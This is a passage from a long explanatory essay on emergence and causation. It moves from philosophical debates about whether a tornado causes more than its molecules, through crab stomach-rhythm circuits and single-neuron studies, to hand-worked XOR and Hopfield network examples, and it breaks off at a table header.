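She also gives a version of the account in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent numbers needed to specify a system's state. A column of air 100 metres wide and a kilometre high contains about 2 × 10³² molecules, and specifying the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. In the idealised vortex, the core's radius, the peak wind speed and the air density are enough to calculate the wind and the pressure drop at any distance from the axis.

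Emery (2024), in *Metaphysical Emergence within Physics*, considers this version more promising for physics because she doubts that talk of powers can show where emergence occurs until philosophers agree on what powers are. She gives the example of a coffee mug, whose ordinary behaviour physicists can predict without tracking its particles. But the laws for the particles allow a tiny chance that the mug will lift off the table by itself, so it is unclear whether the details of the particles are irrelevant to its behaviour or almost never matter.

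### The parsimony objection

Reductionists can accept that the tornado has only some of the arrangement's powers and still deny that it is anything additional. The philosopher John Heil suggests that a word such as "red" applies to many lower-level properties that resemble one another imperfectly, and does not name a further property. The word "tornado" could also apply to many arrangements of air that are alike in some respects. Wilson replies that this resemblance may itself be a higher-level feature. She also thinks that reductionists need to give a reason for not taking tornadoes at face value and have not yet given one.

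In *Metaphysical Emergence*, a review of Wilson's book, Ney (2022) raises a different objection. Some philosophers hold that a property is nothing more than its causal powers. On that view, if every power of the tornado is also a power of the molecules' arrangement, the tornado seems reducible to something microphysical. Ney credits Kim with a similar argument from 2010. She complains that Wilson treats her as denying that higher-level properties exist, when her point is that they exist and are reducible.

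Wilson's better reply is that the laws for molecules need each molecule's position and velocity as input. Someone who knows only the tornado's radius and peak wind cannot use those laws to work out what any molecule will do next. Wilson concludes that the higher-level feature is not itself a lower-level feature, even though it follows from lower-level features.

This reply shows that the tornado's features cannot replace a complete description of the molecules, but they may still be incomplete facts about the molecules. The average height of a school class, for example, is a fact about the pupils even though it doesn't determine how tall any particular pupil is. A reductionist can say the same about the radius of the tornado's core.

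### The 2024 exchange

In 2024, the journal *Argumenta* published several criticisms of Wilson's book, with her replies. The philosopher Karen Bennett argued that one can avoid double causation without counting powers. On her test, two causes overdetermine an effect only if the effect would still have occurred had either cause happened without the other.

The two rocks meet this condition because either would have broken the window alone, but the tornado and the arrangement do not meet it. The roof might well have come off if there had been a tornado with a slightly different arrangement. But if the arrangement makes a tornado inevitable, the arrangement cannot occur without one, so half of the test cannot be applied.

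In her reply in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) tries to give a counterexample. Billy and Suzy agree that each will throw a ball at a window only if the other does. Had either not thrown, neither would have, yet their throws clearly overdetermine the broken window. The example doesn't seem to work against Bennett's test, which depends on what would have happened if Billy had thrown and Suzy had not. Billy would have broken the agreement, but the window would still have broken, so the test gives the right answer.

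Wilson's other objections are stronger. Judgements about what would have happened depend on which possible situations one counts as most similar to the actual one, and philosophers have no agreed standard for this. Second, some strong emergentists think that the parts guarantee the whole's properties in every possible world. Their view could pass Bennett's test too, so the test does not separate the weak view from the strong one.

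Bennett also objected that Wilson makes having powers part of her definition without showing that anything meets it. Wilson agrees that the definition alone cannot show this, and says she makes the case for particular phenomena later in her book. Bennett's last worry was that powers would have to be countable, like pebbles in a bucket. Wilson replies that features are the causes, and that saying two features share a power means only that their contributions to an effect overlap. So on her view the missing roof has two causes.

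McLaughlin agrees that her view is compatible with causal closure, but thinks it leaves unexplained how an emergent event can cause effects that would have occurred in exactly the same way without it. The tornado is an easier case than he suggests, because without it the air would not have been arranged as it was, and the roof would probably have stayed on.

McLaughlin also notices a gap in Wilson's definition of weak emergence. It requires a law that links the parts to the whole, but does not require this law to follow from physics. If the law were basic, the whole could meet the definition in a world that was not fundamentally physical. He suggests adding that requirement. Judging by simulations of tornado formation, the tornado would probably meet the added requirement.

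### Proportionality

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a different reason to credit the whole. He imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo concluded that redness is the better candidate for the cause, because it includes what mattered and leaves out what did not. He called such a cause proportional to its effect.

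Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, so an object's redness and scarletness do not compete as causes. Yablo thought that mental states and brain states are related in the same way. If he is right, the tornado and the arrangement of its molecules do not compete either. The arrangement includes the velocity of every molecule, but the roof would still have come off if any of them had moved slightly differently. The tornado leaves out these irrelevant details, so it is the better cause.

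This is a strong argument against crediting the exact arrangement, but it does not quite support naming the tornado as the cause. A weak tornado would have left the roof in place, and a straight wind of the same strength could have removed it. The cause most proportional to the loss of the roof is an upward pressure difference greater than its fastenings could withstand, which is still a macro-property. The tornado's rotation matters more to other effects, such as the swirling pattern of fallen trees.

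Whether proportionality answers Kim depends on what causation is. McLaughlin reports that, according to a leading reply to Kim, he wrongly treats causes as things that produce their effects, when causation is a matter of what depends on what. If causes must produce their effects, the molecules alone tore off the roof. If a cause is whatever would have made a difference, the wind speed is a better candidate, because a much lower speed would have saved the roof and a small change in the molecules would not have. Kim could agree about what would have saved the roof and still say that this identifies the most informative explanation, not an additional cause.

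The production view has its own difficulty. Ney notes that philosophers of physics have generally doubted whether causal concepts apply to fundamental physics. Its equations relate a system's state at one time to its state at another, without picking out one event as the cause. If these philosophers are right, Kim cannot assume that every physical effect has a cause at the lowest level. Wilson thinks this doubt can be resisted and regards it as a minority position.

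### Screening off

Franklin and Robertson (2024), in *Emerging into the rainforest*, develop a related idea using probabilities. They count an entity as emergent if it takes part in novel regularities that "screen off" lower-level details. In their example of a kettle, the motion of the molecules affects whether the water boils, but once we know the water is at 100 °C, knowing more about each molecule does not change the probability that the water will boil.

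For the roof, let *A* be the roof's coming off, *B* the wind and pressure around the house, and *M* the exact arrangement of the air. Screening off requires two things:

P(*A* given *M*) > P(*A*)

P(*A* given *B* and *M*) ≈ P(*A* given *B*)

The first line means that the arrangement is relevant when one knows nothing else, and the second means that it adds almost nothing once one knows the wind and pressure. The two sides are only approximately equal because a roof may be so close to breaking loose that a tiny fluctuation decides whether it does. Franklin and Robertson accept such exceptions, since most laws outside fundamental physics have them. For the same reason, they reject Wilson's requirement that degrees of freedom drop out completely.

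The choice of macro-state also matters. Franklin and Robertson point out that a person's total cholesterol does not screen off the details relevant to heart disease, because the risk depends on how much of it is high-density and how much is low-density. Similarly, "a tornado is over the house" does not screen off the details relevant to the roof, because the danger depends heavily on the wind speed.

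Their requirement of novelty excludes some cases that pass the probability test. If two stars orbit each other, an astronomer can use their common centre of mass to calculate the pair's path around a distant black hole without following each star. But the pair obeys the same law of gravity as the stars do, so Franklin and Robertson do not count it as an additional entity. A tornado has a better claim, because the relation between its peak wind and its central pressure has no counterpart among the laws for single molecules.

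Kim could reply that screening off also works in the other direction. The exact arrangement fixes the wind and pressure, so anyone who knows the arrangement learns nothing more about the roof from knowing the wind and pressure too. But the wind and pressure allow nearly the same prediction with far less information. Franklin and Robertson say they presume a satisfactory solution to Kim's problem, and they use screening off to decide which higher-level entities are real.

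### How a tornado acts on its own air

The tornado also seems to affect the air inside it. Philosophers call a whole's effect on its own parts downward causation. The idea sounds mysterious if it means that the whole changes its parts at the same moment that they make it what it is, like someone lifting a chair while sitting on it.

The parcels of air in a tornado together maintain the pressure difference that bends each parcel's path, so where a parcel goes over the next second depends on how the whole vortex is moving now.

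This influence reaches the parcel only through the air next to it. If someone replaced that air with other air at the same pressure and velocity, the parcel would at first move exactly as before, even if there were no tornado further out. But without the rest of the vortex to maintain the low pressure, it would soon stop circling.

Kim did not object to effects of this kind. He remarked that when a bird flies away, its cells and molecules go with it. The state of the whole at one time affects the parts at a later time, so nothing has to act on itself at a single moment. Bedau holds that all the effects of a weakly emergent whole come from its parts. If so, the whole cannot compete with them as an extra force would.

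The effect is still worth describing at the level of the whole. To predict where a parcel of air will be in ten seconds, a meteorologist needs to know the shape of the vortex, and would learn little from studying that parcel alone.

### Hoel's measure of causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to settle by calculation whether a coarse description of a system can be causally better than a fine one. In 2013 he and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed comparing the two by their effective information. To calculate it, one imagines setting the system to each of its possible states equally often, then works out how much the chosen state reveals about the next one. The result is in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

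Take a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. From D, it always stays in D. If one starts it equally often in all four states, the four possible next states are also equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all uncertainty if it was D. If it was A, B or C, three possibilities remain, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Three quarters of the starts are of this kind, so:

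effective information = 2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into a single macro-state leaves D as the other. Each macro-state always leads to itself. If we start the system equally often in each, there is one bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the fine one, even though it follows completely from it. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

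The gain comes from leaving out noise. Knowing whether the system started in A, B or C doesn't help predict what happens next, and the grouping drops that distinction. This resembles proportionality, with the advantage that it can be measured.

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the equal weights are not part of the causal system under study. Their objection is easy to check here because the two calculations use different interventions. The system is in D a quarter of the time when the four states have equal weight, and half the time when the two groups do. The table shows the result when both descriptions use the same interventions.

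| How often the system starts in D | Four states (bits) | Two groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, A, B and C share the other half equally. Within each row, the two descriptions carry the same information. Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, so the entire gain comes from the change in interventions. In general, if the interventions stay the same, grouping states together cannot add information about what happens next.

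The choice would matter greatly for a tornado. Someone who gave equal weight to every possible arrangement of the air would almost never test a tornado, because nearly all of those arrangements are disordered.

Hoel revised the theory in 2025 in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The new version scores a description by how reliably each state leads to a particular next state and how rarely different states lead to the same one. It also measures what each scale adds to the finer ones, instead of picking out a single best scale. For the four-state system, such a score can be calculated by dividing the effective information by its maximum, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. In the first row of the table, the fine description scores 0.41 and the coarse one 0.81. In the second, they score 0.5 and 1. The coarse description scores higher in both rows, so its lead no longer depends on changing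 the interventions.

The coarse description now leads because its score is divided by a smaller number. It has fewer distinctions to predict and predicts them all, whereas the fine description must also predict which of A, B and C comes next. That is a real advantage for a scientist choosing what to measure, but it does not refute Kim. The fine description still contains everything in the coarse one, so he could say that both describe the same cause.

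## The stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters: what single nerve cells explain

Parcels of air in a tornado are much alike, so nobody tries to explain a tornado by a single parcel. But nerve cells differ in type and connections, and in small animals the loss of one can change behaviour, so it is reasonable to ask whether a single cell ever explains what a circuit does. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, is a good test because biologists know most of its wiring.

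The ganglion has only 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and works the rear part of the stomach, which filters food. The gastric mill rhythm repeats every 5 to 15 seconds and moves the stomach's teeth, which grind food.

### How two silent neurons can alternate

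A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane and fires brief pulses, called spikes, when that voltage rises high enough. One neuron inhibits another if its activity lowers the other's voltage. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, inhibit each other, and that each has a slow current that builds up when its voltage is low and pushes the voltage back up. They can then alternate as follows:

1. A fires and holds B's voltage down, so B is silent.
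2. The low voltage switches on B's slow current, and B's voltage creeps up despite the inhibition.
3. B's voltage reaches the level at which B begins to inhibit A.
4. A's voltage falls, so A stops inhibiting B, and B fires freely.
5. The slow current builds up in A, and the same steps follow with the roles reversed.

Biologists call this mechanism escape. In the alternative, called release, the active neuron gradually tires until it no longer inhibits its partner, which then starts to fire. The neurons that time a leech's heartbeat combine the two, according to *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches*.

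Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, trace the idea to the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown. In 1911 he showed that a cat's spinal cord can produce the rhythm of stepping without sensory signals from the legs. He proposed that two centres in the cord inhibit each other, but realised that this does not guarantee a rhythm, because one side can keep the other silent for ever unless something tires or recovers.

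In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) built such pairs from living crab neurons. When drugs cut these neurons off from the rest of the ganglion, they are silent, and raising their voltage makes them fire steadily, not in bursts. A computer read both neurons' voltages and injected into each the current that an inhibitory connection from the other would have produced, along with the slow current. The two neurons then fired in alternating bursts.

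The alternation is a property of the pair, but it depends on the slow current in each cell as well as on the connections. Whether increasing that current speeds up or slows down the rhythm depends on how the cells are coupled. When Morozova and colleagues increased it, escape circuits sped up because the silent neuron recovered sooner, while release circuits slowed down because the active neuron kept firing for longer.

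### Cells that keep time on their own

One neuron, the anterior burster, can fire in regular bursts by itself, so the pyloric rhythm doesn't depend on such a pair. The anterior burster is electrically connected to two other neurons, and the three fire together as a pacemaker. The pacemaker inhibits the lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and a group of pyloric neurons (PY), which fire as they rebound from the inhibition. LP rebounds sooner, so in each cycle the pacemaker fires first, then LP, then PY. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* attributes the rhythm to the pacemaker, and the timing of LP and PY to the inhibition they receive and their own membrane currents.

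*Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* describes how most of the well-studied gastric mill rhythms come from two neurons that inhibit each other. In *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) could still start the gastric mill rhythm after switching off the pyloric pacemaker. They succeeded in all nine preparations at 11 and 15 °C, but only in some at 19 and 21 °C.

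The pacemaker neuron can produce a rhythm on its own, so rhythms don't always come from interactions among neurons. But its bursts come from several currents that flow through different channels in the cell's membrane and affect one another through the voltage. The rhythm therefore comes from interactions among parts if the parts are channels, but not if they are cells.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

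Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used simulations to find out how precisely the pyloric circuit has to be tuned. Their simplified circuit had three model cells: a pacemaker, an LP and a PY. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the strengths of their membrane currents. The cells had seven connections, or synapses, with strengths from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance. At 0 a synapse has no effect, and at 100 it almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage. Four synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, so the number of circuits was:

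5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000.

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 per cent, the three cells burst in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the period and the length of each burst, were all within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 per cent of the original set.

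The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged in strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of successful circuits. Prinz and colleagues also selected groups of circuits whose 15 features were all within 10 per cent of those of a chosen circuit. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the full range.

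The rhythm is therefore multiply realisable, but the settings still matter. Nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the strict test. A synapse can have almost any strength, but only if the other settings suit that strength.

The simulations also show the limits of what a single cell can explain. Every combination of cells produced a realistic rhythm with some synapse strengths but failed with others, and no circuit worked if the synapse from LP to PY had a strength of 100 nanosiemens. Even a complete description of all three cells is therefore not enough to predict whether the circuit will work. A single cell explains more about the circuit's period. Fast, medium and slow circuits contained different pacemakers, and Prinz and colleagues concluded that the pacemaker's own period largely determines the circuit's. They used only pacemakers that burst by themselves, so they did not test whether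 the circuit could produce a rhythm without one.

Simulations can show that a circuit would work, but not that any animal has it. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examines the conclusion that real circuits vary as widely as the simulated ones. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements showing that the strength of a membrane current in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. This is evidence that real cells vary, though not necessarily over the full range in the simulations. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 different circuits with similar rhythms and found that changes to the cells' own currents disrupted them more easily than changes to the synapses did.

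Circuits that produce the same rhythm can also respond differently to stress. Morozova and colleagues found that escape and release circuits can be practically impossible to distinguish by their spikes, yet escape circuits tolerated warming much better. Knowing only the rhythm is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to heat. In Franklin and Robertson's terms, the rhythm does not screen off the cellular details that determine that response.

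### Neurons that respond to one person

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave single cells a larger role. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he proposed that sensory systems represent the world as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. He thought that each active neuron at the highest levels stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. But the first principle of his doctrine is that behaviour depends on the organised pattern of interactions between cells.

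In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) found neurons that seem to fit Barlow's description. Eight epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted in their brains for clinical reasons, looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and places. When a picture made a neuron fire, the researchers showed other pictures of the same person or thing. They recorded 993 signals, each from a single neuron or a small cluster. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, place or thing.

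*Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a neuron that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 other pictures. Researchers later found that such neurons could also respond to a person's written or spoken name.

This neuron is probably one of many that respond to Aniston, since an electrode would almost certainly have missed a single such cell among many millions. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston with her former husband, Brad Pitt. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* attributes each concept to a group of cells, in which activity in some members spreads to the rest.

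Researchers also cannot test a neuron with every possible picture. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events* (2026) found 314 neurons that responded to exactly one of the pictures in the experiment, and 86 of them also responded to the matching written name. It notes that neurons that did not respond might have responded to a concept the researchers did not show. Likewise, a neuron that responded to one picture may also respond to others outside the set.

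### Neurons that trigger a whole behaviour

A command neuron, in the strict sense, is necessary and sufficient to start a particular behaviour. The fruit fly's moonwalker neurons are a standard example. Activating them makes the fly walk backwards, and *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that they are also necessary for this. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes single cells in zebrafish larvae that could trigger hunting movements without prey present. Destroying the group these cells belong to impaired natural hunting.

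Few neurons meet the strict definition. Even the fly's giant fibres, which trigger an escape jump, are necessary only for the fast kind of take-off, according to *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila*. Ordinary walking involves far more cells. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* cites an imaging study of the neurons that carry signals from the fly's brain to its equivalent of a spinal cord. About 60 per cent of those observed took part in walking.

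A neuron that can start a behaviour may need many others to carry it out. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024), in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, studied fly neurons that researchers had thought could drive behaviours alone. They found that these neurons directly activate larger networks. Without those networks, neurons that normally recruit many others produced only simple, stereotyped movements. Finding a neuron that triggers a behaviour therefore doesn't explain how the animal carries it out.

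### Signalling, being needed and explaining

Recording from a neuron can show that it signals something, but not that the animal needs the neuron or that the neuron explains a behaviour. The Aniston neuron signals that a picture shows Aniston, at least among the pictures used, but nobody removed the neuron to see whether the patient could still recognise her.

Removing a neuron shows whether a behaviour depends on it, but the result can vary with the animal's state. A well-fed roundworm relies almost entirely on one type of sensory neuron to avoid the smell of octanol. After an hour without food, it also relies on two other types, according to *Allocating structure to function*.

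Explaining a behaviour requires knowing what a cell does with its inputs and how other cells use its output. For example, LP fires before PY partly because LP receives mostly fast-acting inhibition from the pacemaker, while PY receives mostly slow-acting inhibition. When the pacemaker stops firing, the fast inhibition wears off first. This explanation involves the connections between cells as well as the particular cells.

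In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated a processor with 3,510 transistors, the switches that carry out its calculations, as it started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 affected one or two games.

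Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who relied on damage alone might conclude that one of them was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that only one of the games happened to need. Recordings were also misleading, because the activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it.

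Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains. Their processor has one type of transistor and works deterministically, whereas brains have many types of neuron and can reorganise after damage. After such reorganisation, a neuron that normally contributes to a behaviour can seem unnecessary because others have taken over its role. Jonas and Kording also think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game.

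The experiment gives good reason not to infer a part's function from what stops when the part is removed. It gives less reason to reject removing parts as a method, because biologists worked out the wiring of the pyloric circuit partly by deleting cells. They were studying a simple, regular rhythm and could record from the remaining cells to see what had changed.

### Single cells and population codes

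A population code is a signal carried by many neurons together, and it can carry information that no single neuron does. Suppose two neurons both fire or both stay silent before an animal turns left, and exactly one of them fires before it turns right. If each neuron fires half the time in both cases, recording from one reveals nothing about the turn, but recording from both shows whether they match, and therefore which way the animal will turn.

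*Out of the single-neuron straitjacket* (2025) reports a related effect in real neurons. It examined neurons whose overall firing did not reveal which way the subject would respond or which colour was the goal. When the analysis counted only the spikes that were coordinated with those of a group of other neurons, a population of such neurons revealed both at rates well above chance.

In other cases, the population mainly repeats what single neurons signal. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) tested whether neurons in a monkey's brain all follow one shared variable during a decision. The researchers could fit a shared-variable model in 24 of 30 sessions, and it described the spikes about as well as separate models for each neuron. If the neurons do share a variable, each one carries a noisy version of the decision, and combining their signals gives a more reliable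 reading.

Single neurons can also signal categories. *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex drive population dynamics and behavior in taste decision-making* (2026) analysed 626 neurons in mice that had to lick left or right depending on a taste. At some point in the task, 26.7 per cent signalled whether the taste was sweet or salty, and 18.2 per cent signalled the choice of side. But at any one moment, at most 10.7 per cent signalled the taste or the choice in any of the ways the researchers tested. The neurons involved changed during the task, so a recording from one cell would miss much of how the decision developed.

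A population code can carry information that no single neuron has, but its accuracy still depends partly on the properties of individual cells. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties*, found that a population's accuracy depends on the number of cells, their size and how long fluctuations in the background noise last.

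## A network of a few units: the tornado analogy checked by hand

Biologists know most of the wiring of a crab's stomach ganglion, but they have to measure or estimate the strengths of its connections. In an artificial network we can read every number directly, and we can work through a network of a few units on paper. Two such networks show which parts of the comparison with a tornado hold. One computes a logical function, and the other stores a pattern and repairs it when it is damaged.

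### One or the other but not both

A landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs can be wired so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR). Its inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

A network with three units can compute it. Two are hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output. Each unit fires, meaning its activation is 1, if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Otherwise its activation is 0.

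- Hidden unit 1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5.
- Hidden unit 2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.
- The output unit fires if hidden unit 1 minus hidden unit 2 exceeds 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden unit 1 turns on when at least one input is on, and hidden unit 2 turns on when both are. The output unit turns on when hidden unit 1 is on and hidden unit 2 is off.

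No single unit of this kind can compute XOR directly from the inputs, whatever its weights. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*, and their sum must exceed 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*. The unit therefore fires when both inputs are 1, which XOR does not allow.

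In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams give a more intuitive reason. A network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but XOR requires the same output for the inputs that have least in common, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hidden units can recode the inputs so that those needing the same output become more alike. In the table, the two middle rows have different inputs but identical hidden activations.

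The output unit's activation matches XOR in every row, but it computes XOR only in combination with the hidden units that feed it. If it were connected directly to the inputs with the same weights and threshold, it would fire only when x1 is on and x2 is off.

The same three units can also compute other functions. If the weights of the two connections to the output unit are swapped, the output unit would fire only when hidden unit 2 is on and hidden unit 1 is off, which never happens. If both weights are 1, the network computes ordinary "or", so the output unit also fires when both inputs are on.

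Other networks can compute XOR. Rumelhart and colleagues describe one with a single hidden unit, which detects that both inputs are on, and direct connections from the inputs to the output. When they trained a network with this layout, it reached a different solution after 558 passes through the four cases, with a hidden unit that came on when neither input was on. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice. Both times, the network had two hidden units and ended with weights that gave the right answer for two of the four cases and an output of 0.5 for the other two.

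XOR is the smallest case of the parity problem, in which the output should be 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. The hand-built network can be extended to more inputs. The first hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and their weights to the output unit alternate between 1 and −1. With three inputs on, the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and fires. Rumelhart and colleagues found that training produced solutions of this kind, which they had not thought of beforehand.

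### Why a purely linear network collapses into one layer

The thresholds are essential. If each unit passed on its weighted sum instead, both hidden units would pass on x1 + x2, and the output would be 0 for every input.

Other weights would not help. Let the hidden units pass on *a*x1 + *b*x2 and *c*x1 + *d*x2, and let the output unit give them weights *e* and *f*. Then:

output = *e*(*a*x1 + *b*x2) + *f*(*c*x1 + *d*x2) = (*ea* + *fc*)x1 + (*eb* + *fd*)x2.

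A single unit with the weights *ea* + *fc* and *eb* + *fd* would give the same output. The same step can merge each additional layer, so a linear network with a hundred layers can do no more than a network with one. Ideal amplifiers connected in a line merge in the same way. If only the output unit had a threshold, the network would reduce to a single threshold unit, which cannot compute XOR.

In a linear network, switching on x1 changes the output by the same amount whatever x2 is. In the XOR network, switching on x1 turns the output on if x2 is off, and turns it off if x2 is on. The effect of x1 therefore depends on x2, which requires a non-linear step between the inputs and the output.

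The common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero also works in place of a sharp threshold. If one hidden unit applies it to x1 + x2 and another applies it to x1 + x2 − 1, then the first minus twice the second is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Antikythera's *Learning* describes such a function as turning the presence or absence of a pattern into an approximate yes or no, which lets the next layer respond to more abstract patterns.

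### A memory made of six units

Signals in the XOR network travel only from the inputs to the output, whereas parcels of air in a tornado affect one another. A closer parallel is the network in Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Hopfield, a physicist, knew that interactions among many simple parts produce magnetic domains and vortices in fluids. He asked whether interactions among simple neurons could also produce collective behavior useful for computation. His main example was a memory that recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy.

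A small version has six units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and every unit connects to all the others. Suppose it stores this pattern:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The weight between two units is the product of their stored values, so it is +1 if the values are the same and −1 if they differ. The units update one at a time in random order. A unit becomes +1 if its weighted sum is positive, becomes −1 if the sum is negative, and keeps its value if the sum is zero.

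Now change unit 2 from −1 to +1 and leave the others alone. When unit 2 next updates, it receives signals from units 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, in that order:

(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −5.

The sum is negative, so unit 2 returns to −1. If another unit updates first, it keeps its value. Four of its neighbours have the right value and one has the wrong value, so its sum has size 3 and the same sign as its current value.

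Now suppose we delete unit 5 with all its connections and flip unit 2 again. Unit 2's weighted sum is now −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4, so it still returns to −1. The other remaining units keep their values because each has three correct neighbours and one incorrect one. Unit 5's value is lost, but the other five units can still correct an error.

With three units left, the memory can still correct one wrong value. With two, the result depends on which unit updates first. If the correct unit does, it changes to fit the wrong one, and both end up with the opposite of their stored values.

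This opposite pattern is also stable, although nobody set out to store it. Reversing all six values leaves the product of any two unchanged, so the weights fit the opposite pattern as well as the original. Hopfield assigned each state of such a network a number he called its energy, which an update never raises. In this six-unit network, the energy is the weight between each pair of units times their two current values, summed over all 15 pairs, with the sign reversed.

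| Units with the wrong value | Number of such states | Energy | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −15 | Stored pattern |
| 1 | 6 | −5 | Stored pattern |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | Stored pattern |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | Depends on which unit updates first |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | Mirror image |
| 5 | 6 | −5 | Mirror image |
| 6 | 1 | −15 | Mirror image |

*They used physics to find patterns in information* (Davour, 2024) repeats Hopfield's comparison with a ball that rolls through a landscape and stops in the nearest valley. The landscape here has two valleys of equal depth.

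The table also lets us predict where the network will end up without simulating it, by counting the wrong values. If three are wrong, we need to know which unit updates first. The small memory is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's narrower sense, and neither is the XOR network.

Hopfield's network can store several patterns. Each weight is then the sum of the products for all the patterns. Suppose the six units also store +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1. The product for units 1 and 2 is −1 in the first pattern and +1 in the second, so their weight becomes 0, yet both patterns are stable. In a large memory, most connections affect many patterns at once, so no single connection holds a particular memory.

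In Hopfield's simulations, a network of 100 units almost always kept five random patterns intact. When it stored fifteen, it retained only about half of them well. He also stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85 per cent of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. The weights that store the patterns also produce these unintended states, so a stable collective state need not be a memory.

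A linear memory cannot select one pattern in this way. Hopfield considers one that has learned a separate response to each of two stimuli. If its input is 60 per cent the first stimulus and 40 per cent the second, it mixes the two responses in the same proportions, and the result is generally meaningless. For the same mixture, his non-linear network would, with high probability, give the complete response to the first stimulus.

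### Three claims about single units

People who say that no single neuron explains what a network does may mean any of three things. The two small networks show that these claims are different.

| Claim | XOR network | Six-unit memory |
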